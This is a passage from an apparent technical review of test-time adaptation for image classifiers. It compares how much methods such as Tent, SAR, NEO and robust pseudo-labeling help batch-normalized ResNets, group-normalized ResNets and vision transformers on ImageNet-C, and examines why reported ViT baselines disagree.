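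Comparing the two sets of ResNets gives a rough idea of how much the GN recipe matters. Severity 3 in Niu and colleagues' experiments is about as hard as the shuffled mixture of all severities that Schneider and colleagues used, since the BN network scored 39.7% on the first and 38.9% on the second. The GN networks scored 54.0% and 42.7%, respectively. Both are group-normalized ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so the 11-point difference between them presumably comes mostly from the recipe. Normalization may account for only about four of the 14 points by which the public GN network beats the public BN network.

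A training recipe can have an effect of this size. Schneider and colleagues found that the strongest augmentation they tested raised a ResNet-50's unadapted accuracy from 39.2% to 58.1% without any change to BN or the architecture.

On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, however, Zhao and colleagues report an error of 44.3% for a ResNet-26 with BN and 30.9% for one with GN. They describe a single pretraining procedure, which suggests that the two networks differ mainly in their normalization, but they do not specify how they trained the GN version. Normalization may therefore matter more for small networks, or at high severity, than it appears to in the ImageNet comparison.

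*Adapt in the Wild*, a newer paper that extends the experiments of Niu and colleagues, does not remove the confound because it still uses public weights for the same three networks.

### One architecture, several baselines

The ViT's 29.9% is surprisingly low. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2022) reviews several studies that found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks, and others in which more pretraining data made ViTs more robust. Yet this ViT did no better than a ResNet-50 with GN, despite being pretrained on more than ten times as many images.

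Reported baselines for "ViT-B/16" disagree partly because the name specifies only an architecture, the base-size model with patches 16 pixels wide. Kojima and colleagues list variants that were trained differently. DeiT learns partly from another network's predictions, BeiT starts with self-supervised learning, and AugReg relies on augmentation. We would expect their baselines to differ, but these training differences don't explain why even one set of weights has more than one reported baseline.

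*Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024), which introduced FOA and also has Niu as lead author, reports an unadapted accuracy of 55.5% at severity 5. A footnote points to the same AugReg file that produced 29.9% a year earlier. The main text says the model was trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class set, and doesn't mention the larger dataset in the file's name. The table compares these two baselines with two others, with accuracies averaged within groups of corruptions.

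| ViT-Base, severity 5 | Noise | Blur | Weather | Contrast | Elastic, pixelation, JPEG | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 8.1% | 28.4% | 36.1% | 44.1% | 40.9% | 29.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 24.1% | 27.7% | 35.3% | 43.2% | 42.9% | 33.1% |
| Su and colleagues | 33.9% | 31.5% | 55.1% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 39.8% |
| *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* | 57.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% | 32.6% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

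#### The same file at 29.9% and 55.5%

If the weights are the same, the difference must come from how the model was loaded or evaluated. A faulty copy of ImageNet-C is unlikely, because Niu and colleagues measured 18.0% for the BN ResNet-50 in the 2023 experiments, the same figure Su and colleagues obtained for theirs, and the two sets of results agree closely on individual corruptions. The cause seems to have affected only the ViT.

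The ViT scored higher in 2024 on 14 of the 15 corruptions, often by a wide margin. Its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 56.8% on Gaussian noise, and even on altered brightness, the easiest corruption, it rose from 54.7% to 77.7%. Accuracy fell only on contrast, from 44.1% to 32.6%.

A mismatch in input scaling could produce this pattern. Before an image enters a network, the software subtracts a fixed mean from each color value and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For ImageNet-trained networks such as ResNet-50, Schneider and colleagues used a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for red, with similar values for green and blue. AugReg ViTs expect 0.5 for both. The two settings turn the darkest and brightest possible red values into different numbers:

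$$\text{AugReg: }\ \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1,\quad \frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=1\qquad\quad \text{ResNet: }\ \frac{0-0.485}{0.229}\approx-2.1,\quad \frac{1-0.485}{0.229}\approx2.2$$

A ViT given the ResNet version would get every image with its contrast more than doubled. That would probably hurt accuracy on most images, and it would double the amplitude of any noise. But it would partly restore images whose contrast a corruption had reduced, and contrast is the only corruption where the 2023 figure is higher.

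This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't confirm the explanation. A change in timm between the two papers, or another difference in how the software loaded the model, might also be responsible. Running the file once with each scaling would test the explanation with little compute.

#### The baselines in between

The 33.1% average reported by Zhao and colleagues appears closely related to the 29.9% average. Outside the noise group, the two sets of results differ by at most 3.4 points on each corruption, and both are 47.2% for fog. On the three noise corruptions, Zhao and colleagues' results are 15 to 16 points higher, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the averages.

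Such a close match suggests the same weights and processing but different noisy images. Zhao and colleagues' GN ResNet-50 partly fits this explanation, since its average accuracy is a point lower than Niu and colleagues' but its accuracy on noise is about three points higher. Research groups have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, as noted in the discussion of mCE, so Zhao and colleagues may have used a milder version of the noise. But they do not name the ViT file they used, so this is also a guess.

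The 39.8% that Su and colleagues report probably reflects different weights. They took their ViT from torchvision, which distributes several versions of ViT-B/16. One was trained on ImageNet alone, while others were first pretrained on billions of Instagram photographs. Su and colleagues do not state which version they used. Their model's results across corruptions differ from those of the other baselines, with contrast by far its worst corruption.

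Numerical precision can also affect the baseline. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* includes quantized versions of its ViT, which store numbers with fewer bits so that the model can run on small devices. Unadapted accuracy fell only from 55.5% at 32 bits to 54.1% at 8 bits, but it dropped to 47.7% at 6 bits. On Gaussian noise, the 6-bit model lost almost 13 points. A ViT on a phone may therefore have a much lower baseline than the one published for the same architecture.

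### What can be said about the transformer baseline

Most recent papers report the higher figure. *FOZO* (2026) reports 55.6% for an unadapted ViT, using a random 5,000 images per corruption instead of all 50,000, and its results on individual corruptions are all within about a point of those from 2024. Murphy and colleagues also reported a 55.6% baseline in 2025. This agreement makes 55.5% the better estimate for an unadapted AugReg-style ViT-B/16, although the papers may share code and so may not be independent confirmations.

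ViT-B/16 is more accurate before adaptation than a standard BN ResNet-50, whichever reported baseline is used. Its lead at severity 5 is 12 points with the lowest baseline and more than 37 with the highest. Its advantage over the GN ResNet-50 is much less certain, because the ViT is either level with it or 25 points ahead.

A lower baseline also leaves more errors for adaptation to fix. A ViT that starts at 29.9% accuracy misclassifies about 70 of every 100 images, compared with about 45 for one that starts at 55.5%. If incorrect input scaling did cause the lower figure, some of the extra errors came from the experimental setup and would occur even on uncorrupted images. Part of the gain from adaptation could then come from compensating for the scaling, since the LN scales and shifts that Tent updates can partly offset a change in the size of the activations. A large gain from the 29.9% baseline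 is therefore weaker evidence that adaptation helps transformers with corrupted images than the same gain from 55.5%.

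## How much does adaptation add to group-normalized networks and vision transformers?

Adaptation improves vision transformers considerably, and it can also help a ResNet-50 with group normalization. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the most effective method cut the ImageNet-C error of a ViT-Base by 29 points, compared with 23 for the batch-normalized ResNet-50 and 12 for the group-normalized one. The ViT-Base figure is probably inflated, because that network started from one of the doubtful baselines. When a ViT-Base started with higher accuracy, the better gradient methods improved it by roughly 8 to 18 points.

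### Three networks in one benchmark

The TTAB benchmark runs every method on the same streams with oracle tuning. On ImageNet-C, a method takes up to 25 update steps on each batch. The software saves the weights before the first step and after every step, scores each saved copy on the batch using the true labels, and continues online adaptation from the best one.

Selecting weights this way is generous, but it doesn't give a strict upper bound, because the weights that do best on one batch can be a bad starting point for the next. On CIFAR-10-C, it improved accuracy on the first several batches, but accuracy then fell quickly. One of the online results below is worse than the source model, which could never happen with a true upper bound, since leaving the weights unchanged is always an option.

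| ImageNet-C error, severity 5 | ResNet-50, BN | ResNet-50, GN | ViT-Base, LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.4% | 70.4% | 66.9% |
| Re-estimation only | 72.3% | – | – |
| Tent, episodic | 70.3% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Tent, online | 61.9% | 76.8% | 43.3% |
| SAR, online | 59.1% | 58.0% | 37.8% |
| Absolute gain with SAR | 23.3 points | 12.4 points | 29.1 points |
| Relative error reduction with SAR | 28% | 18% | 43% |

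The transformer gained most by either measure. That contradicts the simple claim that adaptation adds little outside BN networks.

The two ResNets differ in total gain, but SAR helps them by similar amounts once the BN network's statistics have been re-estimated. Re-estimation brings the BN network's error to 72.3%, close to the GN network's starting error of 70.4%. SAR then removes 13.2 points from the BN network's error and 12.4 from the GN network's, leaving them about a point apart. The GN network therefore seems to miss only the gain from replacing stored statistics. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because the networks probably had different training recipes.

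The GN network's gain is also uneven across corruptions. SAR reduced its error on motion blur from 81.2% to 57.8%, but raised it from 83.9% to 94.0% on elastic distortion and increased it slightly on defocus and glass blur. Tent made this network worse on 11 of the 15 corruptions, a failure discussed in a later section.

In the episodic results, where Tent had only one batch to adapt on, it lowered error by 0.5 points on the GN network, 0.8 on the ViT and 12.1 on the BN network. Most of the BN gain came from re-estimating the normalization statistics. GN and LN networks have no stored statistics to replace, so nearly all of Tent's benefit has to build up over many batches, and it should help little when only a few dozen images are available.

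On CIFAR-10-C the order changes. The table adds SHOT, which updates everything except the final classifier, and test-time training (TTT).

| CIFAR-10-C error, severity 5 | ResNet-26, BN | ResNet-26, GN | ViT-Small, LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 44.3% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| Tent, online | 21.7% | 36.8% | 8.1% |
| SAR, online | 21.9% | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| SHOT, online | 21.0% | 20.8% | 7.4% |
| TTT, online | 20.0% | 20.2% | 5.9% |

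Here the BN network gained the most accuracy, up to 24.3 points, and the ViT-Small gained the least, up to 8.3. But the ViT made few errors before adaptation, and test-time training removed 58% of them, compared with 55% for the BN network. Tent lowered the GN network's accuracy by 5.9 points, while SAR raised it by only 1.5 and SHOT by 10.1, so results from one method are not enough to judge a type of network.

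### How a network without stored statistics can gain

Changing the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of an LN network can undo part of a corruption. A ViT-Base has 25 LN layers with 768 channels each, for a total of 38,400 scales and shifts, less than 0.05% of its weights.

Take two tokens from the small array used earlier, (1, 3, 4, 8) from image A and (8, 5, 2, 2) from image B, and suppose a corruption adds 4 to channel 1 everywhere. LN normalizes each token over its own channels, so the extra 4 disturbs all of them. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the layer's output changes by these amounts:

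| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token from image A | +1.18 | −0.68 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| Token from image B | +0.14 | −0.36 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Average | +0.66 | −0.52 | −0.21 | +0.07 |

Subtracting the average change from $\beta$ removes the part of the change that the tokens share. Channel 1 is then 0.52 too high for image A and 0.52 too low for image B. A shared shift can't do better, because the corruption affects each token differently. The scale $\gamma$ can also reduce a channel that now carries mostly noise.

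In a BN network, re-estimating the normalization statistics gives a correction directly from the batch. Entropy minimization adjusts the network in small gradient steps, and its loss falls as predictions become more confident, whether or not the activations return to their clean values. This may be why Tent needs so many batches on a ViT.

#### Which weights to update

Kojima and colleagues tested whether the scales and shifts are the right weights to change. They used a ViT-B/16 with an unadapted error of 61.9% at severity 5, batches of 64 images and the same learning rate for every method. Besides Tent they ran SHOT-IM, which minimizes

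$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H(\hat y_i)\;-\;H\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat y_i\right).$$

The left term is Tent's loss, and the right term lowers the loss when predictions vary across the batch. Suppose there are two classes and two images. If the model gives both images 90% for the same class, each prediction and their average have entropy 0.33, so the loss is 0. If it gives 90% to a different class for each image, the average prediction is 50–50 with entropy 0.69, and the loss falls to −0.37. Predicting the same class for every image thus no longer minimizes the loss.

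Kojima and colleagues' own method, CFA, records the average features of the training images in advance, overall and for each class, along with higher moments of the overall distribution. At test time it updates the network so that the features of the test images match these records. CFA therefore needs more than unlabeled test data, though Kojima and colleagues point out that BN networks also store training statistics.

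| Weights updated (ViT-B/16) | Error with Tent | Error with SHOT-IM | Error with CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN scales and shifts | 50.6% | 45.7% | 43.9% |
| Class token only | 59.4% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| All except the classifier | 56.2% | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| All weights | 59.1% | 44.0% | 41.8% |

The class token is an extra learned vector that passes through the network with the image patches, and the classifier uses its final state. Changing only its starting value does little. For Tent, the LN weights are clearly the best choice. Updating more weights makes Tent much worse on some corruptions, such as fog, where updating all weights raised the error from 62.9% to 88.8%. SHOT-IM and CFA, which have a safeguard in the loss, gain about two more points when more weights are updated.

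Later work partly supports this. In their survey of online methods, Wang and colleagues tested CoTTA, which learns from a slowly changing copy of the model, updating either only the LN parameters or the full model. Error on ImageNet-C was 72.4% with LN updates and 85.2% with full updates, compared with 63.2% without adaptation. This shows that full updates are riskier, but limiting updates to LN was not enough to improve on the unadapted model.

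#### Re-centering the final features

NEO, the gradient-free method of Murphy and colleagues, does something closer to re-estimation in an LN network. It keeps a running average $\tilde\mu$ of the feature vectors $h$ that enter the final linear layer, and subtracts this average before classifying. With weights $W$ and offsets $b$ in the final layer, the class scores become

$$W(h-\tilde\mu)+b \;=\; Wh+(b-W\tilde\mu).$$

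So NEO amounts to giving each class a new constant offset. If a corruption pushes every image toward "jellyfish", NEO lowers the "jellyfish" score of every image by the same amount. Suppose a single feature separates cats from dogs, with positive values meaning "cat" and negative values "dog", and a clean image of each gives +2 and −2. A corruption that adds 3 turns these into +5 and +1, so both images are classified as cats. The average is now 3, and subtracting it restores +2 and −2.

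This works only if much of the shift is common to all images. Murphy and colleagues tested this with Gaussian noise on a ViT-Base by comparing each photograph's features before and after corruption. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.44. Subtracting the difference between the average noisy and average clean features raised it to 0.51. A deployed model has no clean versions of the images to average, but subtracting the noisy average alone gave 0.49. They explain this by neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class cluster together and, with balanced classes, the overall average is zero. The theory relies on idealized assumptions, so the measurement is better evidence.

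NEO also improved accuracy on 999 classes after adapting to images of one other class, which is consistent with a shift shared across classes. By contrast, T3A, an older method that estimates a separate center for each class, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on the ViT tested by Kojima and colleagues and lowered it by 0.1 points on the one tested by Zhao and colleagues. With 1,000 classes and batches of 64, T3A estimates most centers from few images.

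With one batch, NEO raises a ViT-Base's accuracy by 3.6 points and removes about 8% of its errors. This is well below the 10 to 13 points that re-estimation gives a BN ResNet-50, but NEO corrects only one layer, while re-estimation corrects 53. Murphy and colleagues report consistent improvements across three ViT architectures. They also found that NEO outperformed seven other methods, including Tent and SAR, after 512 images. That comparison favors NEO, because 512 images make only eight batches of 64, and gradient methods need more than that to adapt a ViT.

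### How much of the transformer's gain comes from a low baseline?

The ViT in TTAB may have the same weights as the one that reached 55.5% without adaptation in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, perhaps because the latter's inputs were scaled correctly. The adapted network's result is much less impressive compared with that higher baseline.

| ViT-Base accuracy, severity 5 | Noise | Blur | Weather | Contrast | Elastic, pixelation, JPEG | All 15 |
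|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTAB, unadapted | 24.1% | 27.7% | 35.3% | 43.2% | 42.9% | 33.1% |
| TTAB, after online SAR | 54.0% | 58.7% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 69.8% | 62.2% |
| Higher baseline, unadapted | 57.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% | 32.6% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

On noise and weather, a 30-point gain from adaptation brings the network only to about where the unadapted network starts in the other set-up. On altered brightness, SAR reaches 77.1%, slightly below the 77.7% that the unadapted network scores in the other set-up. The adapted network still beats this higher baseline on blur, contrast and the last group. Overall, it scores 29.1 points above its own baseline but only 6.7 above the higher one. This suggests that much of the reported gain came from fixing a problem that the corruptions hadn't caused. SAR's gain from the higher baseline could differ from 6.7 points, since a network that starts better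 may also finish better.

Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, confirmed TTAB's ranking with more limited tuning. They used labels to choose settings only on Gaussian noise, then kept those settings for the other 14 corruptions. The best online method they tested was EATA, which combines ETA's image selection with a penalty for moving too far from the source weights.

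| Accuracy, severity 5 | ResNet-50, BN | Gain | ViT-B/16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2% | – | 31.6% | – |
| Re-estimation | 31.7% | 13.5 | – | – |
| Tent | 43.8% | 25.6 | 51.1% | 19.5 |
| SAR | 45.9% | 27.7 | 63.3% | 31.7 |
| EATA | 48.3% | 30.1 | 64.8% | 33.2 |

The ViT again gained more than the ResNet-50 with SAR and EATA, but less with Tent, which left it at 18.7% accuracy on snow and 20.0% on frost, where EATA reached 67.7% and 66.2%. Ten passes over the data instead of one raised EATA's accuracy by only two or three points on either network. But the baseline of Yu and colleagues shows the same pattern as the one in TTAB, with only 55.4% on altered brightness and a relatively good 44.3% on contrast, so their results confirm the size of the gain only for a ViT with the same apparent weakness.

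Kojima and colleagues provide a useful check, because they list the input scaling they used for each network, and for the AugReg ViT-B/16 it is the correct one. Its unadapted error was 49.0%, nearer to the 2024 figure than to the low baselines. The adapted errors from the three studies are much closer together than the unadapted ones:

| AugReg-style ViT-Base | Unadapted error | Adapted error | Gain |
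|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, SAR | 66.9% | 37.8% | 29.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, EATA | 68.4% | 35.2% | 33.2 |
| Kojima and colleagues, SHOT-IM | 49.0% | 38.4% | 10.6 |

The methods and tuning differ, so the agreement should be interpreted cautiously. But the reported gain for this ViT architecture seems to depend mostly on how well the model performs before adaptation. About 11 points is the more credible estimate for a ViT with properly scaled input images.

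### Gains across twelve backbones

Kojima and colleagues also ran SHOT-IM on twelve public networks with the same settings, updating the BN layers of the ResNets and the LN layers of the others. DeiT and BeiT are ViTs with different training. MLP-Mixer also uses LN, but replaces the transformer's attention with simpler layers.

| Network | Error before | Error after | Absolute gain | Relative error reduction |
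|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 23.2 | 28% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 55.7% | 21.7 | 28% |
| MLP-Mixer-L | 77.1% | 62.4% | 14.7 | 19% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 73.3% | 55.1% | 18.2 | 25% |
| ViT-B | 61.9% | 45.7% | 16.2 | 26% |
| DeiT-S | 59.9% | 46.1% | 13.8 | 23% |
| ViT-L | 53.4% | 42.0% | 11.4 | 21% |
| DeiT-B | 52.9% | 39.9% | 13.0 | 25% |
| ViT-B, AugReg | 49.0% | 38.4% | 10.6 | 22% |
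| BeiT-B | 48.3% | 37.6% | 10.7 | 22% |
| ViT-L, AugReg | 39.1% | 33.3% | 5.8 | 15% |
| BeiT-L | 35.9% | 28.2% | 7.7 | 21% |

All twelve improved. As the starting error falls, the absolute gain shrinks from 23 points to between 6 and 8, while the share of errors removed stays between 15% and 28%. The networks without batch normalization follow much the same trend as the ResNets, which suggests that the starting error matters at least as much as the normalization layer.

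The MLP-Mixers are the most informative rows because they are LN networks with baselines as poor as a ResNet's. MLP-Mixer-L and ResNet-101 start 0.3 points apart. With SHOT-IM, the ResNet gains seven points more than the Mixer, possibly because it has batch statistics to re-estimate. With CFA, it gains only 1.3 points more (22.1 against 20.8). CFA matches features to stored training averages, which may provide some of the benefit that a BN network gets from re-estimation. This is only one pair of networks, and they differ in almost everything else, so the comparison can't confirm either explanation.

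Gains also depend heavily on corruption severity. CFA lowered BeiT-L's error by 9.9 points at severity 5 and by 1.5 points at severity 1. Averaged over all severities, CFA reduced the error from 24.5% to 19.8%, which Kojima and colleagues present as a record, compared with 44.0% for Tent on a ResNet-50. Most of that improvement came from the backbone, because BeiT-L without adaptation was already 19.5 points better than the adapted ResNet-50, and CFA lowered the error by another 4.7 points.

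### Settings and speed

A small change of settings can turn a transformer's gain from adaptation into a loss. Kojima and colleagues had to clip Tent's gradients, which caps the overall size of each update. Clipping made no difference on mild Gaussian noise. At severity 5, Tent without clipping raised the ViT-B/16's error from 77.7% to 97.3%. With clipping, it lowered the error to 66.3% on average, but the result varied widely between runs.

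The survey by Wang and colleagues appears to have used the same weights, which had an error of 63.2% without adaptation, but it used batches of 16 images. It compared the optimizers Adam and SGD, and also tried Adam with a tenth of the usual learning rate. The table includes two methods not yet described. Conjugate pseudo-labeling resembles Tent but updates the model on each batch before predicting it, and ROID, from 2024, repeatedly averages the adapted weights with the source weights.

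| ViT-Base error, severity 5 | Adam, rate 0.001 | SGD | Adam, rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 77.7% | 67.8% | 55.1% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labeling | 61.0% | 47.6% | 50.6% |
| SAR | 52.7% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| ROID | 46.7% | 93.8% | 56.0% |

Tent lowers the ViT's accuracy by 14 points with the default settings in the left column, but raises it by 8 with the lower learning rate. Each method's best column shows a gain of between 8 and 17 points, in line with the 11 to 18 that Kojima and colleagues found for Tent, SHOT-IM and CFA when they updated the LN weights. However, picking the best column requires labels. Only SAR helps by a similar amount in all three columns.

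Wang and colleagues also tested Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. Without adaptation, its error was 54.6%. With the default settings, Tent raised this to 78.5% and SAR to 55.4%. They report a much lower error of 31.75% for ROID, but this figure is identical to ROID's average on CIFAR-100-C with the ViT and may be a copying error. No other method in the comparison improved Swin by more than 0.3 points. The same default settings also made Tent fail on the ViT, so these results are only weak evidence against adapting Swin.

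Speed is a further condition that most benchmarks leave out. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, let images arrive at a constant rate, as they would from a camera. A method that takes $k$ times as long as plain prediction can adapt only to every $k$-th batch, and the most recently adapted model classifies the rest. Re-estimation keeps up with the stream, while Tent adapts to about one batch in three. In their main experiments, on a BN ResNet-50 with an unadapted error of 82.0%, the limit had these effects:

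| Method | Error without time limit | Error with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |

The time limit reduces only the gain that gradient updates add beyond re-estimating batch-normalization statistics. For SAR, that added gain falls from 12.3 points to 5.1. A layer-normalized transformer has no batch statistics to re-estimate, and its gains from Tent and SAR depend on accumulating updates, so a time limit could plausibly remove a larger share of its gain. NEO would avoid this loss because subtracting an average adds almost no computation.

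## Does pretraining an image classifier on far more data remove the benefit?

Pretraining on billions of images can remove the benefit of re-estimating normalization statistics, but updating weights by gradient descent still helps. A network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram photos gained nothing from new statistics, but its mCE fell by about 11 points when it was trained on its own predictions. The same architecture pretrained only on ImageNet improved by about 23 points, so the extra data more than halved the total gain.

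### Re-estimation after large-scale pretraining

Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the BN statistics of three ResNeXt-101 networks. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups, and the groups in the 32x48d version are six times as wide as those in the 32x8d version. Two of the networks were first trained on Instagram photographs, with hashtags as rough labels, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

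| ResNeXt-101 | Training images | mCE before | mCE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32x8d | ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 | −9.9 |
| 32x8d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 | −0.1 |
| 32x48d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7 | 47.3 | +1.6 |

The two 32x8d networks have the same architecture, including the normalization layers, so the difference between them comes from training, mainly the data. Batch normalization therefore doesn't guarantee a gain from re-estimation, which did some harm on the wider network.

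The Instagram networks' lower starting error doesn't explain the result, because a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet with strong augmentation started even lower, at 44.5, and re-estimation still reduced its error to 38.0.

Changes in training other than extra data can have this effect. Schneider and colleagues also tested ResNets trained only on ImageNet images with SimCLRv2, which learns features from unlabeled images before using any labels.

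| Depth | SimCLRv2, mCE before | SimCLRv2, mCE after | Change | Change for standard ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 72.4 | 68.0 | −4.4 | −14.5 |
| 101 layers | 66.6 | 65.1 | −1.5 | −9.9 |
| 152 layers | 63.7 | 64.2 | +0.5 | −11.3 |

The benefit shrinks as the networks get deeper and disappears at 152 layers, although that network is still far from robust. Converting the SimCLRv2 weights from one software library to another lowered each network's accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points, so it may have affected these results too.

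Nado and colleagues found a similar failure in an EfficientNet, another convolutional design with BN. On ImageNet-C, the network did worse with statistics from the test batch than with the stored ones. It had been trained with Noisy Student, in which a teacher network labels 300 million images from JFT, a private Google dataset, and a student network learns from those labels while noise disturbs its training. Nado and colleagues show the result only in a plot and don't give the network's size, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its magnitude. Noisy Student also changes more than the amount of data, so this comparison is less controlled than the ResNeXt pair.

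#### Why new statistics might stop helping

Nado and colleagues suggest that the stored statistics carry information from pretraining, since the 300 million photographs probably include many that resemble corrupted ones. The statistics alone seem unlikely to hold much of this information, because BN stores only one mean and one variance per channel. If 2% of the pretraining images were noisy, and noise raised a channel's mean by 1.2, the stored mean would rise by only 0.024. Most of what the network learned about noisy images must therefore be in its weights.

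Schneider and colleagues propose that large-scale pretraining removes the shift in means and variances. If a corruption barely changes a channel's mean, replacing the stored mean with a new one has little effect. That fits the smaller Instagram network well. But they infer this because re-estimation didn't help, and they measured the shifts directly only in a ResNet-50. Their proposal also doesn't explain why the wider network got worse.

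Alternatively, a network trained on varied photographs may use the shift. Suppose a channel detects blur, with an average of 0 on sharp photographs and 2 on blurred ones, and later layers rely less on fine edges when its value is high. In a batch where every image is blurred, re-estimation subtracts 2, so the channel averages 0 and the later layers process the images as if they were sharp. This is speculative, but measuring the statistics inside the Instagram networks would help test it. Small shifts would support Schneider and colleagues, while large shifts that the network handles well would support this alternative.

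### Learning from the network's own predictions

The same research group later tested whether gradient methods also stop working on such networks. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares entropy minimization with several kinds of pseudo-labeling, in which a network trains on its own most likely class as if it were the correct label. The paper uses "self-learning" for both.

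Many pseudo-labels are wrong on corrupted images, and the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_i$, reacts strongly to them. Rusak and colleagues replaced it with a loss designed for noisy labels and called the result robust pseudo-labeling:

$$\ell=\frac{1-p_i^{\,q}}{q},\qquad i=\arg\max_c\,p_c,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the most likely class. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. They used $q=0.8$ for their main results.

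The difference is clearest in the gradient with respect to the score $z_i$ that the network gives class $i$ before converting scores to probabilities:

$$\text{cross-entropy: }\ \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}=-(1-p_i)\qquad\quad\text{robust: }\ \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}=-p_i^{\,q}\,(1-p_i).$$

With 1,000 classes, one image's top class may have a probability of 0.9 and another's only 0.1. Cross-entropy pushes the two top-class scores up with strengths of 0.10 and 0.90, so the less certain label counts nine times as much. With $q=0.8$, the strengths are 0.09 and 0.14, so it counts only about one and a half times as much.

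The labels can come from the network's current weights or from an older copy. With a ResNet-50 on the corruptions used for tuning, mCE was 49.2 when the copy was updated after every step, 49.7 when it was updated once per epoch (one pass through the test images), and 54.0 when it was never updated.

For the convolutional networks, Rusak and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts of the BN layers. They also re-estimated the statistics, except on EfficientNet-L2, a Noisy Student network with about 480 million parameters, where they expected no benefit. These are the resulting mCE values:

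| Network | Unadapted | Re-estimation only | Entropy minimization | Robust pseudo-labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, Instagram | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2, JFT | 28.9 | – | 23.0 | 22.0 |

Rusak and colleagues measured the 28.9 on their own copy of EfficientNet-L2. Their main comparison uses the 28.3 that the model's developers reported, which makes the gain 6.3 points. The better figure is 6.9 points, because they adapted their own copy.

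#### Which part of the gain disappears

For the ResNeXt pair, we can divide the improvement into the part that re-estimation supplies and the part that robust pseudo-labeling adds.

| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Gain from re-estimation | Further gain from learning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 23.4 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | −0.1 | 10.9 | 10.8 |

Instagram pretraining reduced the total gain by 12.6 points, 9.9 from losing the benefit of re-estimation and 2.7 from a smaller gain from learning. As with the ResNet-50, re-estimation and learning may interact. The Instagram network learned while using re-estimated statistics, so some of its 10.9-point gain might depend on them even though they didn't help by themselves.

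EfficientNet-L2 improved while using its stored statistics, so gradient learning on a BN network doesn't always need statistics from the test batch. However, Tent did harm on CIFAR-10-C when Yang and colleagues made it keep the stored statistics. The larger network's stored statistics may have been less out of date, but the loss, learning rate and dataset also differed.

Schneider and colleagues described the earlier experiment under a heading stating that large-scale pretraining alleviates the need for adaptation. Their evidence supports this for re-estimation, but robust pseudo-labeling, which learns by gradient descent, still removed many of the Instagram network's errors. The network's plain error, averaged over corruptions and severities, was 41.2% after re-estimation and 32.4% after robust pseudo-labeling. Error fell on all 15 corruptions, by 13.1 points for glass blur but only 0.5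 for altered brightness.

Adaptation also made up for much of the missing pretraining data. Before adaptation, the Instagram network's mCE was 14.9 points lower than the ImageNet-only network's. After robust pseudo-labeling, the gap was only 2.3 points. Adapting on a few tens of thousands of unlabeled images that share one corruption might therefore provide most of the robustness gained by pretraining on billions of extra photographs. This benefit probably wouldn't carry over to a deployment where the corruption changes from image to image.

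### Could repeated passes or careful tuning explain the difference?

Rusak and colleagues let most networks learn from the test images several times, which is more generous than a single online pass. The Instagram network had four epochs of entropy minimization or two of robust pseudo-labeling. But repetition explains little of the gain, as its mCE on the tuning corruptions shows:

| Epochs | Entropy minimization, rate 0.00025 | Robust pseudo-labeling, rate 0.0025 |
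|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 39.4 |

The first epoch provides 78% of the best improvement with entropy minimization and 93% with robust pseudo-labeling. EfficientNet-L2 was adapted for only one epoch because more would have taken too much compute. More epochs would not have improved the results of re-estimation, which has no updates to accumulate.

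One epoch of adaptation still differs slightly from online adaptation, because these scores measure the network after it has learned from every batch. We should expect a somewhat smaller gain online. However, Rusak and colleagues plot the error of EfficientNet-L2 during a continuous stream, and it falls as more images arrive.

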